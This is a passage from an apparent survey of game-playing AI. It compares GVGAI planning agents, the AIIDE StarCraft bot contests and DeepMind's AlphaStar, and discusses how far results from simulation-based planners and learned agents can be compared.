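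Couëtoux's agent, OLETS, has a small penalty for returning to a situation from the last 10 to 30 steps, which pushes the agent towards new squares when the score gives no guidance. OLETS won 256 of its 500 final games in 2014, ahead of JinJerry with 216 and the sample MCTS agent with 158.

### YBCriber and Iterated Width

YBCriber's search method, Iterated Width, comes from classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with problems like stacking blocks in a given order. Geffner and Geffner (2015) adapted it to GVGAI in *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing*. Like any breadth-first search, it tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, but it discards any state that shows nothing new.

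To decide what counts as new, the agent describes each state as a list of simple facts, such as "there is an alien on square 12" or "the player is on square 7, facing left". The basic version, IW(1), keeps a state only if at least one of its facts has not been true in any earlier state of the same search.

A corridor of five squares might have a key on square 1, the player on square 3 and a locked door on square 5. The player can only move left or right, and the direction it faces doesn't matter. The search first simulates one move in each direction, which puts the player on squares 2 and 4, both of them new. From square 2, moving left picks up the key, and moving right leads back to square 3, which the search discards. From square 4, the player can only go back or bump into the door, so that branch ends.

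The player with the key counts as a different type of object, so "player with key on square 2" is a new fact, and the search can follow the player back to the door. It finds the six-move solution in 14 calls to the forward model. A plain breadth-first search to the same depth needs up to 126 calls.

In this corridor, IW(1) discards only exact repeats. In a larger game, it also discards states that are new only as combinations of facts it has already seen. Suppose the player pushes a box one square to the right and then steps back. The box was already on its new square just after the push, and the player was already on the old square before the push, so IW(1) discards the state. This makes it hard to push a box, walk around it and push it in another direction, as the warehouse puzzle Sokoban requires. The next version, IW(2), keeps a state if any pair of facts is new, so it would keep this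 one.

IW(1) has the advantage of limiting the size of the search. It keeps a state only if that state contains a fact not seen earlier in the search. A board of 100 squares with ten types of object has at most 1,800 facts, so IW(1) keeps at most 1,800 states. Even so, trying four actions from each would take 7,200 calls, fifteen times the usual budget for one move.

Iterated Width ignores chance, since it simulates each action only once from any state. If a monster next to the player happens to move away in that one simulation, a deadly square looks safe. Geffner and Geffner therefore had the agent simulate every available action ten times before each search and consider only the actions with the fewest immediate deaths.

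They ran IW(1) against the sample agents on three sets of ten games, with 25 runs per game and 40 milliseconds per move:

| Wins out of 250 | IW(1) | Breadth-first search with the safety check | Sample MCTS | Sample open-loop MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 145 | 125 | 89 | 93 |
| Second set | 104 | 84 | 68 | 70 |
| Third set (mostly puzzles) | 45 | 48 | 49 | 42 |

Breadth-first search with the safety check also beat both MCTS agents on the first two sets, so discarding familiar states accounts for only part of IW(1)'s lead. The rest seems to come from trying actions systematically and avoiding immediate death. With a full second per move, IW(1) rose to 191 and 183 wins on these sets, against 108 and 77 for the sample MCTS agent. Extra time didn't help IW(1) on the puzzles, where Geffner and Geffner got much better results with IW(2). Researchers kept using the idea of discarding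 familiar states after the contests, and Lipovetzky's *Planning for Novelty* covers its applications in control and reinforcement learning.

### YOLOBOT

In a game without chance, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so an agent can search for a complete winning sequence and then play it out, which it can't do in a game with chance. Tobias Joppen, Miriam Moneke and Nils Schröder, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, built YOLOBOT around this difference.

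An agent can test whether a game is random by simulating the same action from the same state several times. Any difference in the results proves that it is, but identical results don't rule it out, because a rare event, such as an alien's 1-in-100 chance of dropping a bomb, may not have occurred.

YOLOBOT initially assumes that a game does not involve chance. It plays *nil* (no action) while it runs a best-first search, which always continues from the position that a rule of thumb rates as most promising. According to Perez-Liebana and Gaina's *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning*, it waits until it finds a solution, reaches a limit on game steps or discovers that the game involves chance. If it stands still for 100 steps of a 2,000-step game, it can make about 48,000 calls to the forward model before moving, instead of 480. This suits puzzles where nothing happens until the player moves, but standing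 still can be dangerous in a game with approaching enemies.

If the game involves chance, YOLOBOT switches to a modified MCTS. *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search* (Joppen, Moneke and colleagues, 2016) describes how the agent builds a knowledge base as it plays, including the types of objects in the game and the approximate effects of actions. It uses this knowledge to give untried actions a starting value that favours promising squares, and to bias rollouts towards those squares instead of leaving them purely random.

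When a rollout ends in a loss, the agent goes back one move and tries up to four alternatives. If one of them avoids the loss, the agent passes that result up the tree instead. It also drops actions that have the same effect as doing nothing, such as pressing Left at the left edge of the board in Aliens.

YOLOBOT won between 41.6 and 63.8 percent of its runs, depending on the set of games. Perez-Liebana and Gaina call its win rate the highest in the history of the contests.

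### MaastCTS2

Dennis Soemers wrote MaastCTS2 as a master's student at Maastricht University, after agents based on Iterated Width and path-finding had overtaken MCTS in 2015. He kept MCTS but tried to get more information out of each simulation. Soemers and colleagues tested his changes to MCTS on 60 games.

Several of the agent's changes to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) borrow from Iterated Width. Before the tree search begins, the agent simulates each action several times, removes the actions that most often lose immediately, and gives the others an initial average score. This helps in games that are slow to simulate, where MCTS may otherwise have to choose before it has tried every action once. The agent also discards tree nodes that show nothing new compared with similar ones, so that it doesn't split its few simulations between nearly identical moves.

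Another addition, loss avoidance, is meant for games like Frogs, where the player has to cross a busy road. Almost every random rollout ends with the player hit by a truck, so every route across looks bad, and standing still looks best until time runs out. When a rollout ends in a loss, MaastCTS2 replays it up to the last move, tries the other moves available there, and uses the best result to score the earlier moves. This way, one fatal last move doesn't make the moves before it look bad. But replaying takes about as long as the original rollout, so in a game like Frogs the agent gets only about half as many simulations.

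The remaining additions reuse results from earlier simulations. The agent favours actions that have done well before and keeps the useful part of its tree from one move to the next. It also learns a weight for each type of object, which rises when contact with such objects leads to points and falls when it leads to losses. It uses these weights to evaluate positions where the game isn't over.

The two-player version also penalizes movable objects next to walls. Soemers designed the penalty for puzzles like Sokoban, where a box against a wall may be impossible to move to its target. The rule against known games did not prevent tailoring an agent to a type of game.

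The best combination of additions to Soemers's basic MCTS raised its win rate from 31.0 to 48.4 percent. YBCriber won 52.4 percent of the same games.

### What a win says about the method

In 2014, the sample MCTS agent came third out of 18, behind only two of the 14 submitted entries, with about 32 percent wins. Nelson (2016), in *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, reports that it came 31st with 12 percent at CEEC, the last 2015 edition, and attributes this to stronger rivals and harder games. Stronger rivals can lower an agent's rank but not its win rate in one-player games, so the fall from 32 to 12 percent must come mainly from the games. For comparison, random moves won 16 percent of the final games in 2014.

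Win rates from different years are hard to compare because the games changed. Perez-Liebana and colleagues put the average win rate of the 2014 and 2015 winners at around 50 percent. If the games got harder while that rate held steady, the winners probably improved. But a new set can be harder for MCTS than for other methods. IW(1) won 56 more games than the sample MCTS agent on Geffner and Geffner's first set and 4 fewer on their third.

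It is also hard to tell which part of a winning agent made it win. Perez and colleagues suggest that the sample MCTS agent lost to OLETS partly because it stores states in its tree, so one chance event can distort the rest of the search. But OLETS also left out rollouts, replaced the average with its own formula and penalised returning to squares it had already visited. Geffner and Geffner's results give a cleaner comparison because the two sample MCTS agents differ mainly in whether they store states. At 40 milliseconds, the agent that stores them won 206 of 750 games and the open-loop agent, which doesn't, won 205. The open-loop agent did better in the 2016 two-player contests, with 179 ranking points to 124. Open-loop search may help, but it is unlikely to explain all of OLETS's lead of 20 percentage points.

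Code quality also affects the results. An agent that wastes half of its 40 milliseconds runs half as many simulations, however good its method, and one that crashes may get no result. In 2016 the organisers disqualified a two-player entry that crashed in every game. Entrants also differed in how long they worked on their agents and how carefully they tuned them. An agent's rank reflects all of these differences as well as its method.

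Still, the top places reflected more than luck. The top three agents of 2014 finished in the same order on the public, validation and final games, and YOLOBOT won on four different sets of secret games over four years. This is good evidence that these programs, as written, are strong at GVGAI games under GVGAI's rules, but their advantage depends on those rules. When Pérez-Liébana and colleagues changed the rewards or made the forward model unreliable, the ranking of the 2014 and 2015 winners changed considerably.

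### The limit on win rates

Perez-Liebana and colleagues conclude that the best approaches rarely win more than 50 percent of the games in the contest sets, and that versions of MCTS and rolling horizon evolution struggle to win more than 25 percent across all the one-player games.

The 25 percent figure matches the results of an experiment that Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe. They ran 14 versions of these methods on 100 public games, with 100 runs per game and 900 calls to the forward model per move, nearly twice what 40 milliseconds usually allows. Win rates ranged from 16.3 to 26.0 percent. The best version was a rolling horizon method that kept its action sequences from one move to the next and added rollouts at the end. An agent that tried random ten-step sequences and played the first action of the best one won 24.3 percent, the same as the best MCTS version. The standard errors were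 about 2 points, so the win rates do not distinguish most of the 14 versions.

The gap between 25 and 50 percent reflects agent design as well as the choice of games. On the same 60 games, Soemers's basic MCTS won 31 percent and YBCriber won 52 percent, so better design can add about 20 points. Nobody found a design that added another 20 points while the contests lasted. The contests ended before recent AI systems arrived, so these figures show where planning agents stood in 2018.

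An agent that wins 50 percent of its runs on average may win most runs in some games and none in others. At 40 milliseconds, IW(1) won at least 20 of its 25 runs in seven of Geffner and Geffner's 30 games and none at all in eight. One of the seven was Infection, where random moves won 22 of 25 runs. The games that agents fail at usually require a long, exact series of moves and give no points along the way. A search that looks only a few steps ahead finds the same score for every move, so it has no basis for choosing among them.

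### The two-player contests

The organisers added the two-player track in 2016. An agent in this track has to guess the other player's moves in its simulations, so it needs an opponent model, which is an assumption about how that player behaves.

*The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux et al., 2017) reports on the first year, which had two rounds with eight submitted agents and five sample agents. Couëtoux's two-player OLETS came second in both rounds and won the yearly championship. Tom Vodopivec's ToVo2 won the first round but came eighth in the second, unchanged. In rough experiments, Vodopivec traced the drop to the way the agent lengthens its rollouts during a search. That setting worked on the earlier sets of games but not on the last one, so a contest decided by ten games can reward a setting that happens to suit those games.

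Five of the eight submitted agents, including the yearly champion and the winners of both rounds, assumed that the other player moves at random. This simple model is fast, which matters when computing time is limited, but it can underestimate the threat from the other player. If a rival with a sword stands next to the player and has five possible actions, it strikes in only about one simulation out of five, whereas a competent rival would strike at once.

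The random model does even worse when the two players must cooperate. A partner who moves at random will almost never do its part at the right moment, so the planner expects plans that depend on help to fail. In most of the cooperative games, win rates were close to zero. In one of them, Fire Truck, the agent that made random moves took first place.

Other opponent models didn't change the ranking much. One entry, webpigeon, assumed the other player would always help and came last in both rounds because most of the games were competitive. In the second round, MaastCTS2 used a model that recorded which moves had been good for the opponent in its simulations and predicted the best of them about half the time. It came third, as it had with a random model in the first round.

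In a later experiment, summarised by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, Gonzalez and Perez-Liebana had nine models play each other inside the same MCTS agent. Two beat a random model. One used move probabilities learned from 20 other games, and the other counted the player's moves so far in the current game. Most entries in 2017 and 2018 still used the random model.

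## Results of the StarCraft contests

Unlike entrants in the GVGAI planning contests, StarCraft bots can't simulate the exact game they are playing. BWAPI, the programming interface, can't copy the game and run the copy ahead, so a bot's author would have to write a separate simulator of StarCraft. Even a perfect simulator would need to start from the current state of the game, and fog of war hides most of the enemy's side. There are also too many possible orders to search the whole game. A player with 50 units and ten sensible orders for each has 10⁵⁰ combinations to choose from in a single frame.

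StarCraft's speed also makes it harder to plan by simulation. GVGAI's sample planner looks ten steps ahead, but ten frames of StarCraft last less than half a second. The average game in the 2021 AIIDE contest took just over 12 minutes, or about 17,600 frames, and a choice such as opening a second base may take several minutes to bring a benefit. To judge that choice by simulation, a bot would have to run many playthroughs of several thousand frames each, with about 42 milliseconds of computing time per frame of the actual game.

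### How authors build a bot

Each player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings, and most bots play only one. Bot authors split the game into smaller problems and write a separate module for each. In a typical frame, the economy module sends idle workers to mine. The production module looks up the next item in the build order, a list of what to construct and train and in what sequence, and the building module finds a place for it. The scouting module records every enemy unit and building that comes into view. The combat module groups nearby soldiers into squads, orders each squad to attack or retreat, and gives each soldier a target.

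Some bots let individual units make decisions. Iron, which won the AIIDE contest in 2016, treats each unit as a separate agent that switches between 25 behaviours, all aimed at destroying the enemy's main base. PurpleWave has a planner for the whole army, but each unit can deviate from its orders.

*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues) lists the techniques of 15 bots active in 2017. All 15 used hand-written rules. Eleven ran simulations of some kind, nine saved files during a contest to learn about opponents, and five used machine learning. KillAll, for example, used Q-learning to choose which type of unit to produce next and hand-written rules for most other decisions. LetaBot used Monte Carlo Tree Search to plan how groups of units should move around the map. This was feasible because the search dealt with a few groups and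 regions instead of individual units and frames.

### Build-order search

In StarCraft, search works best for planning the bot's own economy. Churchill's UAlbertaBot, whose code is public, plans its build orders during the game with a component called BOSS (build order search system). Its author or another module sets a goal, such as a certain number of soldiers, and BOSS searches for the fastest way to reach it.

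This example uses the game's Protoss prices and ignores travel time. The player starts with 50 minerals and 4 workers, called Probes, which each mine about 0.045 minerals per frame, or 0.18 together. The goal is to start a Gateway, the building that trains the first soldiers, as early as possible. A Gateway costs 150 minerals and requires a finished Pylon, which costs 100 minerals and takes 450 frames to build.

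1. The search first tries the direct plan of a Pylon followed by a Gateway. The player needs 250 minerals and has 50, and four Probes mine the other 200 in 1,111 frames. The Pylon is ready well before then, so the Gateway starts at frame 1,111, or after about 46 seconds.
2. The search then tries training one more Probe first, which costs 50 minerals and takes 300 frames. The Pylon now starts at frame 504 and the Gateway at frame 1,171. This is slower, so the search keeps the first plan.
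3. Next, it tries two extra Probes. The Pylon can't start before frame 706 and therefore can't be ready before frame 1,156. That is already later than 1,111, so the search drops this plan without working out the rest of it.

This method, called branch and bound, uses the best time found so far as the bound and abandons any plan that can no longer beat it. The simulation also takes little compute because it skips the frames between purchases.

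An extra Probe takes 300 frames to train and about 1,100 more to mine back its price, so it speeds up only goals more than about 1,400 frames away. A hand-written rule such as "always train five Probes first" would therefore suit only some goals.

Build-order search avoids most of what makes the full game hard to search. The bot can see its whole economy, chance plays almost no part, and the simulator leaves out the enemy. If enemy soldiers kill some Probes, the bot must replan from the new position. The search also can't choose the bot's goal. In UAlbertaBot, the goal comes from a strategy file, which the author can edit without changing the program.

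### Combat simulation

In the 2011 contest, UAlbertaBot waited until it had a set number of soldiers, then kept sending them at the enemy's base without ever retreating. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* says he added the combat simulator SparCraft for 2012, which made the decision to attack or retreat depend on the enemy. The bot copies the soldiers on both sides into SparCraft, with their positions and remaining health, and simulates the fight using simple scripts for both armies. If the bot's side wins the simulation, the squad attacks. Otherwise it retreats. The bot repeats the check as the battle develops.

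Most strong bots now run similar simulations. CherryPi, the bot from Facebook's AI researchers, assumes in its simulations that each enemy unit attacks the closest target, so the result depends on that guess about the opponent, as it does in the two-player GVGAI games. PurpleWave goes further by simulating several tactics for each side, such as charging in, running away or fighting with workers, and choosing the one that does best against the enemy's best reply.

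These simulators leave out a lot to run faster. Jay Scott, who writes the Zerg bot Steamhammer, says in *StarCraft bots* that people consider SparCraft fairly accurate, but he doubts it is good enough to control individual soldiers.

Čertický and colleagues describe a person who exploited the way a bot judged battles. The player ran a single Zergling, a small, cheap unit, up to the bot's army and then led the army around the map while preparing a final attack. The bot may well have calculated correctly that its army could beat one Zergling, but a simulator that covers only the battle does not account for the time the army wastes on the chase.

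### The AIIDE contest from 2010 to 2017

The 2010 edition had 26 entrants across four kinds of game, from small battles to full StarCraft. Ben Weber, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the knockout tournament of about 60 games by hand on two laptops. Overmind, from a team at Berkeley, won the full-game contest with Mutalisks, which are fast flying units. It steered them with potential fields, a method that gives every point on the map a value that attracts or repels units, so that they move towards the better values. The team didn't return in 2011 because they had found that early attacks from any of the three races beat Overmind easily.

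Churchill and Michael Buro took over in 2011, replaced the knockout with a round robin and wrote software to run the games automatically. The number of games rose to 2,340 that year and to 41,580 in 2017, which greatly reduced the effect of luck in the pairings. They also began publishing every entrant's source code, partly so that newcomers could build on earlier bots.

The table gives the top two bots in six editions, with the share of all games that each won:

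| Year | Entrants | Winner | Win rate | Runner-up | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | Skynet | 88.9% | UAlbertaBot | 79.4% |
| 2015 | 22 | tscmoo | 88.5% | ZZZKBot | 87.8% |
| 2017 | 28 | ZZZKBot | 83.1% | PurpleWave | 82.5% |
| 2019 | 13 | Locutus | 90.2% | PurpleWave | 88.9% |
| 2021 | 10 | Stardust | 95.6% | BananaBrain | 79.7% |
| 2023 | 9 | BananaBrain | 84.5% | Stardust | 83.4% |

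Skynet, by the British software engineer Andrew Smith, won again in 2012 with solid, conventional Protoss play. UAlbertaBot won in 2013, after two years in which the same three bots had taken the top three places. In 2014, IceBot led a group of newcomers, and the 2013 version of UAlbertaBot, which the organisers re-entered unchanged, fell to seventh. Such re-entries are the best evidence of progress in the contest results, because a win rate depends on the strength of that year's other entrants. Čertický and colleagues report that bots kept in for comparison did worse each time.

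ZZZKBot, by Chris Coxe, won in 2017 with a simple strategy. It chose among four early attacks from a single base and switched to flying units if the attack didn't end the game. It won 2,465 of its 2,966 games. Many opponents followed a plan chosen before the game and adapted poorly to surprises, so a fast attack they hadn't prepared for could beat them repeatedly.

### Learning from earlier rounds

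ZZZKBot also recorded its wins and losses against each opponent and used the record to set up its next attack. Bots have been able to do this since 2012, when the AIIDE organisers first allowed saved files.

UAlbertaBot was one of the first bots to use the files. In 2012 it chose among three openings with the UCB1 formula. Its win rate rose from 60 percent at the start to 68.6 percent at the end, but two of the openings were poor, and it lost most of the games it spent testing them. Churchill estimates that the bot would have come second instead of third if it had always played its best opening.

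A longer contest gives a bot more time to benefit from learning between rounds. In 2017, Iron led for most of the tournament without learning between rounds, but its win rate slowly fell as its opponents adjusted. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave overtook it around round 85 of 110, so Iron would have won an 80-round tournament with the same entrants.

Steamhammer has far more openings to test. In its last 200 games against BananaBrain in 2022, it tried 65 openings and won only 12 percent. That is about three games per opening, too few to tell a weak opening from an unlucky one. Scott had switched off the experiments against UAlbertaBot. Steamhammer played one very defensive opening in all 200 of those games and won 96 percent.

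An opponent model can help a bot learn faster. According to Scott's *Steamhammer’s version history*, Steamhammer has tried since version 1.4 to recognise an opponent's type of plan, such as an early attack or a quick second base, and to choose a counter for the next game. This may take only one earlier game, whereas a bot that relies on its win rates has to lose several games with an opening before dropping it.

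Authors also do much of this work before the contest. They can play thousands of practice games against the previous year's bots and enter with the learning files already filled. For Dragon, which returned unchanged in 2022, Scott reused the previous year's file, and Steamhammer won 82 percent of its recorded games against that bot. A bot's improvement during the tournament therefore shows only part of what its author's preparation contributed.

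### Learned bots and a scripted winner in 2018

The 2018 contest had 25 ranked entrants. Two were bots from company teams that had trained neural networks to make strategic decisions, and both used hand-written code to control units.

CherryPi came sixth in 2017, winning 69 percent of its games. That version had no trained network and picked its strategy with UCB1. For 2018, Facebook's researchers trained a network to switch between hand-written build orders during the game, based on what the bot had seen of the enemy, and CherryPi came second.

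LastOrder used deep Q-learning to make broad decisions, such as which unit to produce or when to attack, and scripts carried them out. Sijia Xu, who had earlier written the bot Overkill, and colleagues at the Chinese video company Bilibili reported that LastOrder won 83 percent of its games against the bots in the 2017 contest. That would have put it near the top in 2017, but it came 11th in the 2018 contest.

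The two results measure different things. The 2017 bots were a fixed set of opponents that the developers could test against as often as they liked. In 2018, LastOrder faced new and improved bots, some of which learned from each round how to beat it. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from stronger opponents and how much from unfamiliar ones, since both changed at once.

SAIDA, a Terran bot with scripted strategies from a team at Samsung, won the contest. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* presented the result as a sign that older methods could still win. It is weaker evidence against learning in general, since CherryPi, which was partly learned, beat 23 other bots. The learned parts of CherryPi and LastOrder made only the high-level decisions, so their results also depended on how well their programmers had written the rest, and those programmers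 may have had less time for this than SAIDA's.

### Stardust, BananaBrain and the contests since

Locutus rose from fourth place in 2018 to first in 2019. bmnielsen developed it from Steamhammer, which grew out of UAlbertaBot. Such borrowing is common: more than ten of the bots active in 2017 started from UAlbertaBot's code. A bot's rank therefore partly reflects work by earlier entrants. On GitHub, bmnielsen complains that slightly changed copies of Locutus flooded the tournaments in 2018. He therefore forbids others to enter modified versions of his next bot, *Stardust*, without his written consent.

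Stardust won in 2020 and 2021. It is a Protoss bot written in C++ that uses one existing library to analyse the terrain and a modified version of another to simulate battles. In 2021 it won 1,291 of its 1,350 games, including all 150 against Steamhammer and all 150 against Microwave. BananaBrain, in second place, won 24 of its 150 games against Stardust, more than any other bot.

BananaBrain lost 97 games that year by exceeding the time limit, which was over a third of its losses. If it had won all of them, its win rate would have been about 87 percent, still well below Stardust's. McRave lost 145 games the same way. A bot can exceed the limit even without searching the whole game if it simulates too many battles or has to find paths for too many units.

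BananaBrain overtook Stardust in 2022 and won again in 2023 by 1.1 percentage points. Scott's tables in *AIIDE 2023* (2023) show that Stardust won 52 percent of the games between the two and had a winning record against every opponent. BananaBrain finished ahead because it did better against most of the other bots, including UAlbertaBot, which it beat in 99 percent of games to Stardust's 91 percent. Stardust's win rate also slipped after about round 50, and BananaBrain took the lead for good at around round 145.

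Nine bots entered in 2023, down from 28 in 2017. Ten entered in 2024, when PurpleWave came second, and 11 in 2025. According to Scott's *tournament history* of his bot Steamhammer, it won 50 percent of its games in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in 2025, although he improved it each year. In 2025 it also played a randomly assigned race, which is harder. Its opponents were evidently improving too, or weaker bots were staying away.

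In 2024, Scott gave Steamhammer a small learned evaluator that estimates from the current position how likely the bot is to win, at first only in games between two Zerg players. Most of the connections in its neural network are random and fixed, and only the output weights change after each game, so the bot can train it during a tournament on an ordinary computer.

The contest continues in 2026. On the *Steamhammer* page, updated in October 2026, Scott reports that the bot's random-race version had a lower rating than its predecessor on BASIL, a ladder where bots play each other continuously. He thinks it plays better than before but that its rivals have improved rapidly in recent months, and he expects that AI coding is the reason. If he is right, the newest AI is changing these contests mainly by helping people write scripted bots faster, while the bots themselves still run on hand-written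 modules.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, the best-known learned StarCraft player, never entered these contests. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in October 2019. It plays StarCraft II, the 2010 sequel, while the AIIDE contest depends on BWAPI, which works only with the older game, Brood War.

AlphaStar's neural network receives lists of units and their properties and a coarse map of the world, and outputs the next action directly, with no simulator to call during play. It chooses what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before acting again. DeepMind counts about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

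The researchers first trained the network to imitate people by predicting each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players. After this training, the network was already better than 84 percent of ranked human players. Random exploration would probably not have got that far, because a beginner has to make a long sequence of sensible decisions to win even one game.

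They then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays games and adjusts its network towards actions that lead to wins. In StarCraft, an agent that only plays its latest self can go round in circles, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another. DeepMind's answer was a league with three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one per race, trained against themselves and against earlier versions of every agent in the league. They met the opponents they lost to more often.
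- Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, without having to be good against anyone else.
- Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that the whole league had trouble with.

The researchers regularly added frozen copies of all the agents to the league, which grew to nearly 900 players. They also rewarded the main agents for following build orders from human games and penalised them for straying too far from the imitation network, to keep them practising strategies that people use.

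Training AlphaStar took 44 days. Each of the 12 agents had 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and 16,000 games running at once. By comparison, the entire 2017 AIIDE tournament ran on 14 virtual machines over two weeks. Once trained, AlphaStar could play on a single desktop graphics card.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against players who had agreed that they might face it. AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league with all three races and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. In Brood War, the strongest bots were still rated at amateur level in 2017.

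### The dispute over fairness

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa") and Dario Wünsch ("TLO"), by 5–0 each. When DeepMind made the games public in January 2019, many players objected to the conditions. A person has to move the camera to see different parts of the battlefield, but AlphaStar could see all of the visible map at once. During battles it also controlled its units in bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute, more precisely than any person could. DeepMind pointed out that its average rate was low. Critics replied that the average hardly matters, since a few seconds of perfect control can decide a battle, and a battle can decide the game. Komincz won a further live game against a version that had to use a camera.

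For the *Nature* version, DeepMind limited the agent to a camera view and to 22 actions in any five seconds. Network and computing delays also slowed its reactions. Wünsch, who had advised the company on the limits, considered them fair.

AlphaStar could still select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and aim more accurately than people at places outside its camera view. It also never misclicked. Many of the actions counted for a person are repeated clicks that achieve nothing, so matching action counts doesn't guarantee equal control. DeepMind acknowledged the advantages in selecting and aiming but saw no sign that the agent exploited them. In its own experiments, the camera view made the agent weaker.

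The ladder test was limited in a different way because opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar couldn't study its recorded games and practise against its habits, as professionals do before a match and StarCraft bots do between rounds. The 99.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how well AlphaStar would have done against people who had prepared for it over many games.

### StarCraft II agents since AlphaStar

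Later work has concentrated on reducing the cost of training. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), DeepMind trained agents entirely on recorded human games. The best agent beat the original imitation network in 90 percent of games. OpenDILab, a Chinese open-source group, has released DI-star, which includes a trained agent and the code for league training, so that others can start from a strong player.

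Developers have also begun to connect language models to the game. The Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 scored such agents, which receive a description of the game in text and images, on four games. StarCraft II and Pokémon Red each counted twice as much as Super Mario or the number puzzle 2048. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* reports 117 teams and 685 submissions, about ten times as many teams as entered the AIIDE contest that year. Because the ranking combines all four games, a team could place well with a mediocre StarCraft agent, so the overall standings are a weak measure of how well these agents play StarCraft II.

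## The same games with and without a forward model

The GVGAI planners and the StarCraft bots played different games under different rules, so their results don't show how much the simulator mattered. A closer comparison is possible between programs that played the same game, some simulating before each move and others not. Even these programs usually differed in other ways, such as practice time or the amount of computing per move.

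### GVGAI without its simulator

The agents in the 2017 learning track had no forward model and only five minutes to practise each game. Liu gives these points for the four submitted agents and two samples:

| Agent | Method | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| kkunan | Q-learning | 125 | 184 |
| Sample random agent | Random moves | 154 | 178 |
| DontUnderestimateUchiha | Bandit | 149 | 158 |
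| Sample learner | Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning | 149 | 152 |
| ercumentilhan | Sarsa | 179 | 134 |
| YOLOBOT | Heads for a chosen object | 132 | 112 |

These are probably the ranking points that Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe. The best agent in each game gets 25 points, the second 18, the third 15 and so on, so an agent can get a high total by beating weak opponents.

The winner, kkunan, is a simple Q-learning agent by Kamolwan Kunanusont. Its reward is the change in game score at each step. Its discount of 0.8 makes it short-sighted, so a point that arrives ten moves after a shot adds only about 0.11 to the estimated value of shooting. Kunanusont also wrote DontUnderestimateUchiha, which treats the choice of button as a multi-armed bandit problem. It favours buttons that have raised the score and presses a random one about 40 percent of the time.

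Kkunan came last on the training set and beat the random agent by only 6 points on the test set. Ercumentilhan led on the training set but fell to fifth on the test set. In the 2014 planning contest, by contrast, the top three kept their order on all three sets of games. The simplest explanation for the 2017 results is that none of the agents learned much in five minutes.

Liu also compares the best planning and learning scores on the same test set, leaving out one game that had bugs. The best planning score was higher in all nine remaining games, by 216 to 1 in one and 1,117 to 35 in another. The closest result was 31,696 to 29,372. In two of the nine games, the best score in the learning track came from the random agent. The missing simulator doesn't explain the whole gap, since the planning track had attracted more entrants over more years and the learners had very little time to practise.

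YOLOBOT allows a more direct comparison because it competed in both tracks. It won four planning contests but came last in the learning track, 66 points behind random moves. Because the learning track provided no simulator, its developers replaced its tree search with a greedy rule that moved the player towards a chosen object. The agent then had to know which objects were worth touching, and the developers blamed its failure on the collision model they had written for this purpose. With a forward model, YOLOBOT could have found out in simulation that an object was deadly. But it was a planner adapted to a track it was not designed for, so its result is weak evidence of how well a purpose-built learner could do.

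### The 2018 learning track

Only two entries arrived in 2018, when entrants could practise at home without limit on two levels of each game. Both came from the same group at the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences. Each had practised for 1,000 games per level, which took 48 hours in total. For comparison, the organisers also ran some sample learners and OLETS, the winner of the 2014 planning contest, which kept its forward model. The table shows each agent's score in each game, averaged over the three secret levels:

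| Agent | Aliens variant | Lights On | DeceptiCoins variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa entry (first) | −0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Q-learning entry (second) | −1.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random agent (third) | −0.13 | 0 | 2.30 |
| DQN, a sample learner | 20.27 | 0 | No result |
| OLETS, with forward model | 31.13 | 0.73 | 8.77 |

The winning entry did no better than random moves, scoring lower in the Aliens variant and almost the same in the DeceptiCoins variant. Nearly every agent failed at Lights On, a puzzle that the player wins by switching on the lights at the far end of the screen.

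DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, beat OLETS on the first secret level of the Aliens variant by 61.5 to 41.7. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that this level is very similar to one of the two practice levels. On the next level, DQN scored −1 and OLETS scored 48.6. OLETS had not practised on any level, but it could simulate the one it was playing. DQN had no result in the DeceptiCoins variant because the levels differ in size and its network accepts only one screen size.

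The two agents differed in more than access to a simulator. DQN also had to work from a screenshot. It had unlimited practice, but this helped only on the level that resembled one it had practised on.

Ruben Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues, who built the software for the 2018 edition, had already compared three deep learners with planners on eight GVGAI games. According to Liu, in six of the games no learner beat the planners. In Seaquest, a submarine game with a large element of chance, one learner scored almost twice as much as the best planner, an MCTS agent. Torrado's team trained and tested the learners only on the first level of each game.

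### Learned policies on unseen levels

Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, measured how much a policy's results depend on having trained on the same levels. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), in which a neural network outputs a probability for each action (the "actor") and an estimate of the reward that will follow from the current state (the "critic"). When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes it more likely. Each agent played 50 million steps on one or two levels of a game, more than 6,000 times as many as a 2017 entrant could have played in its five minutes. They then tested it on all five levels.

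The table gives the win rates of their basic agent after training on two levels:

| Game | Practice levels | Wins on practice levels | Wins on the three unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens variant | 1 and 2 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
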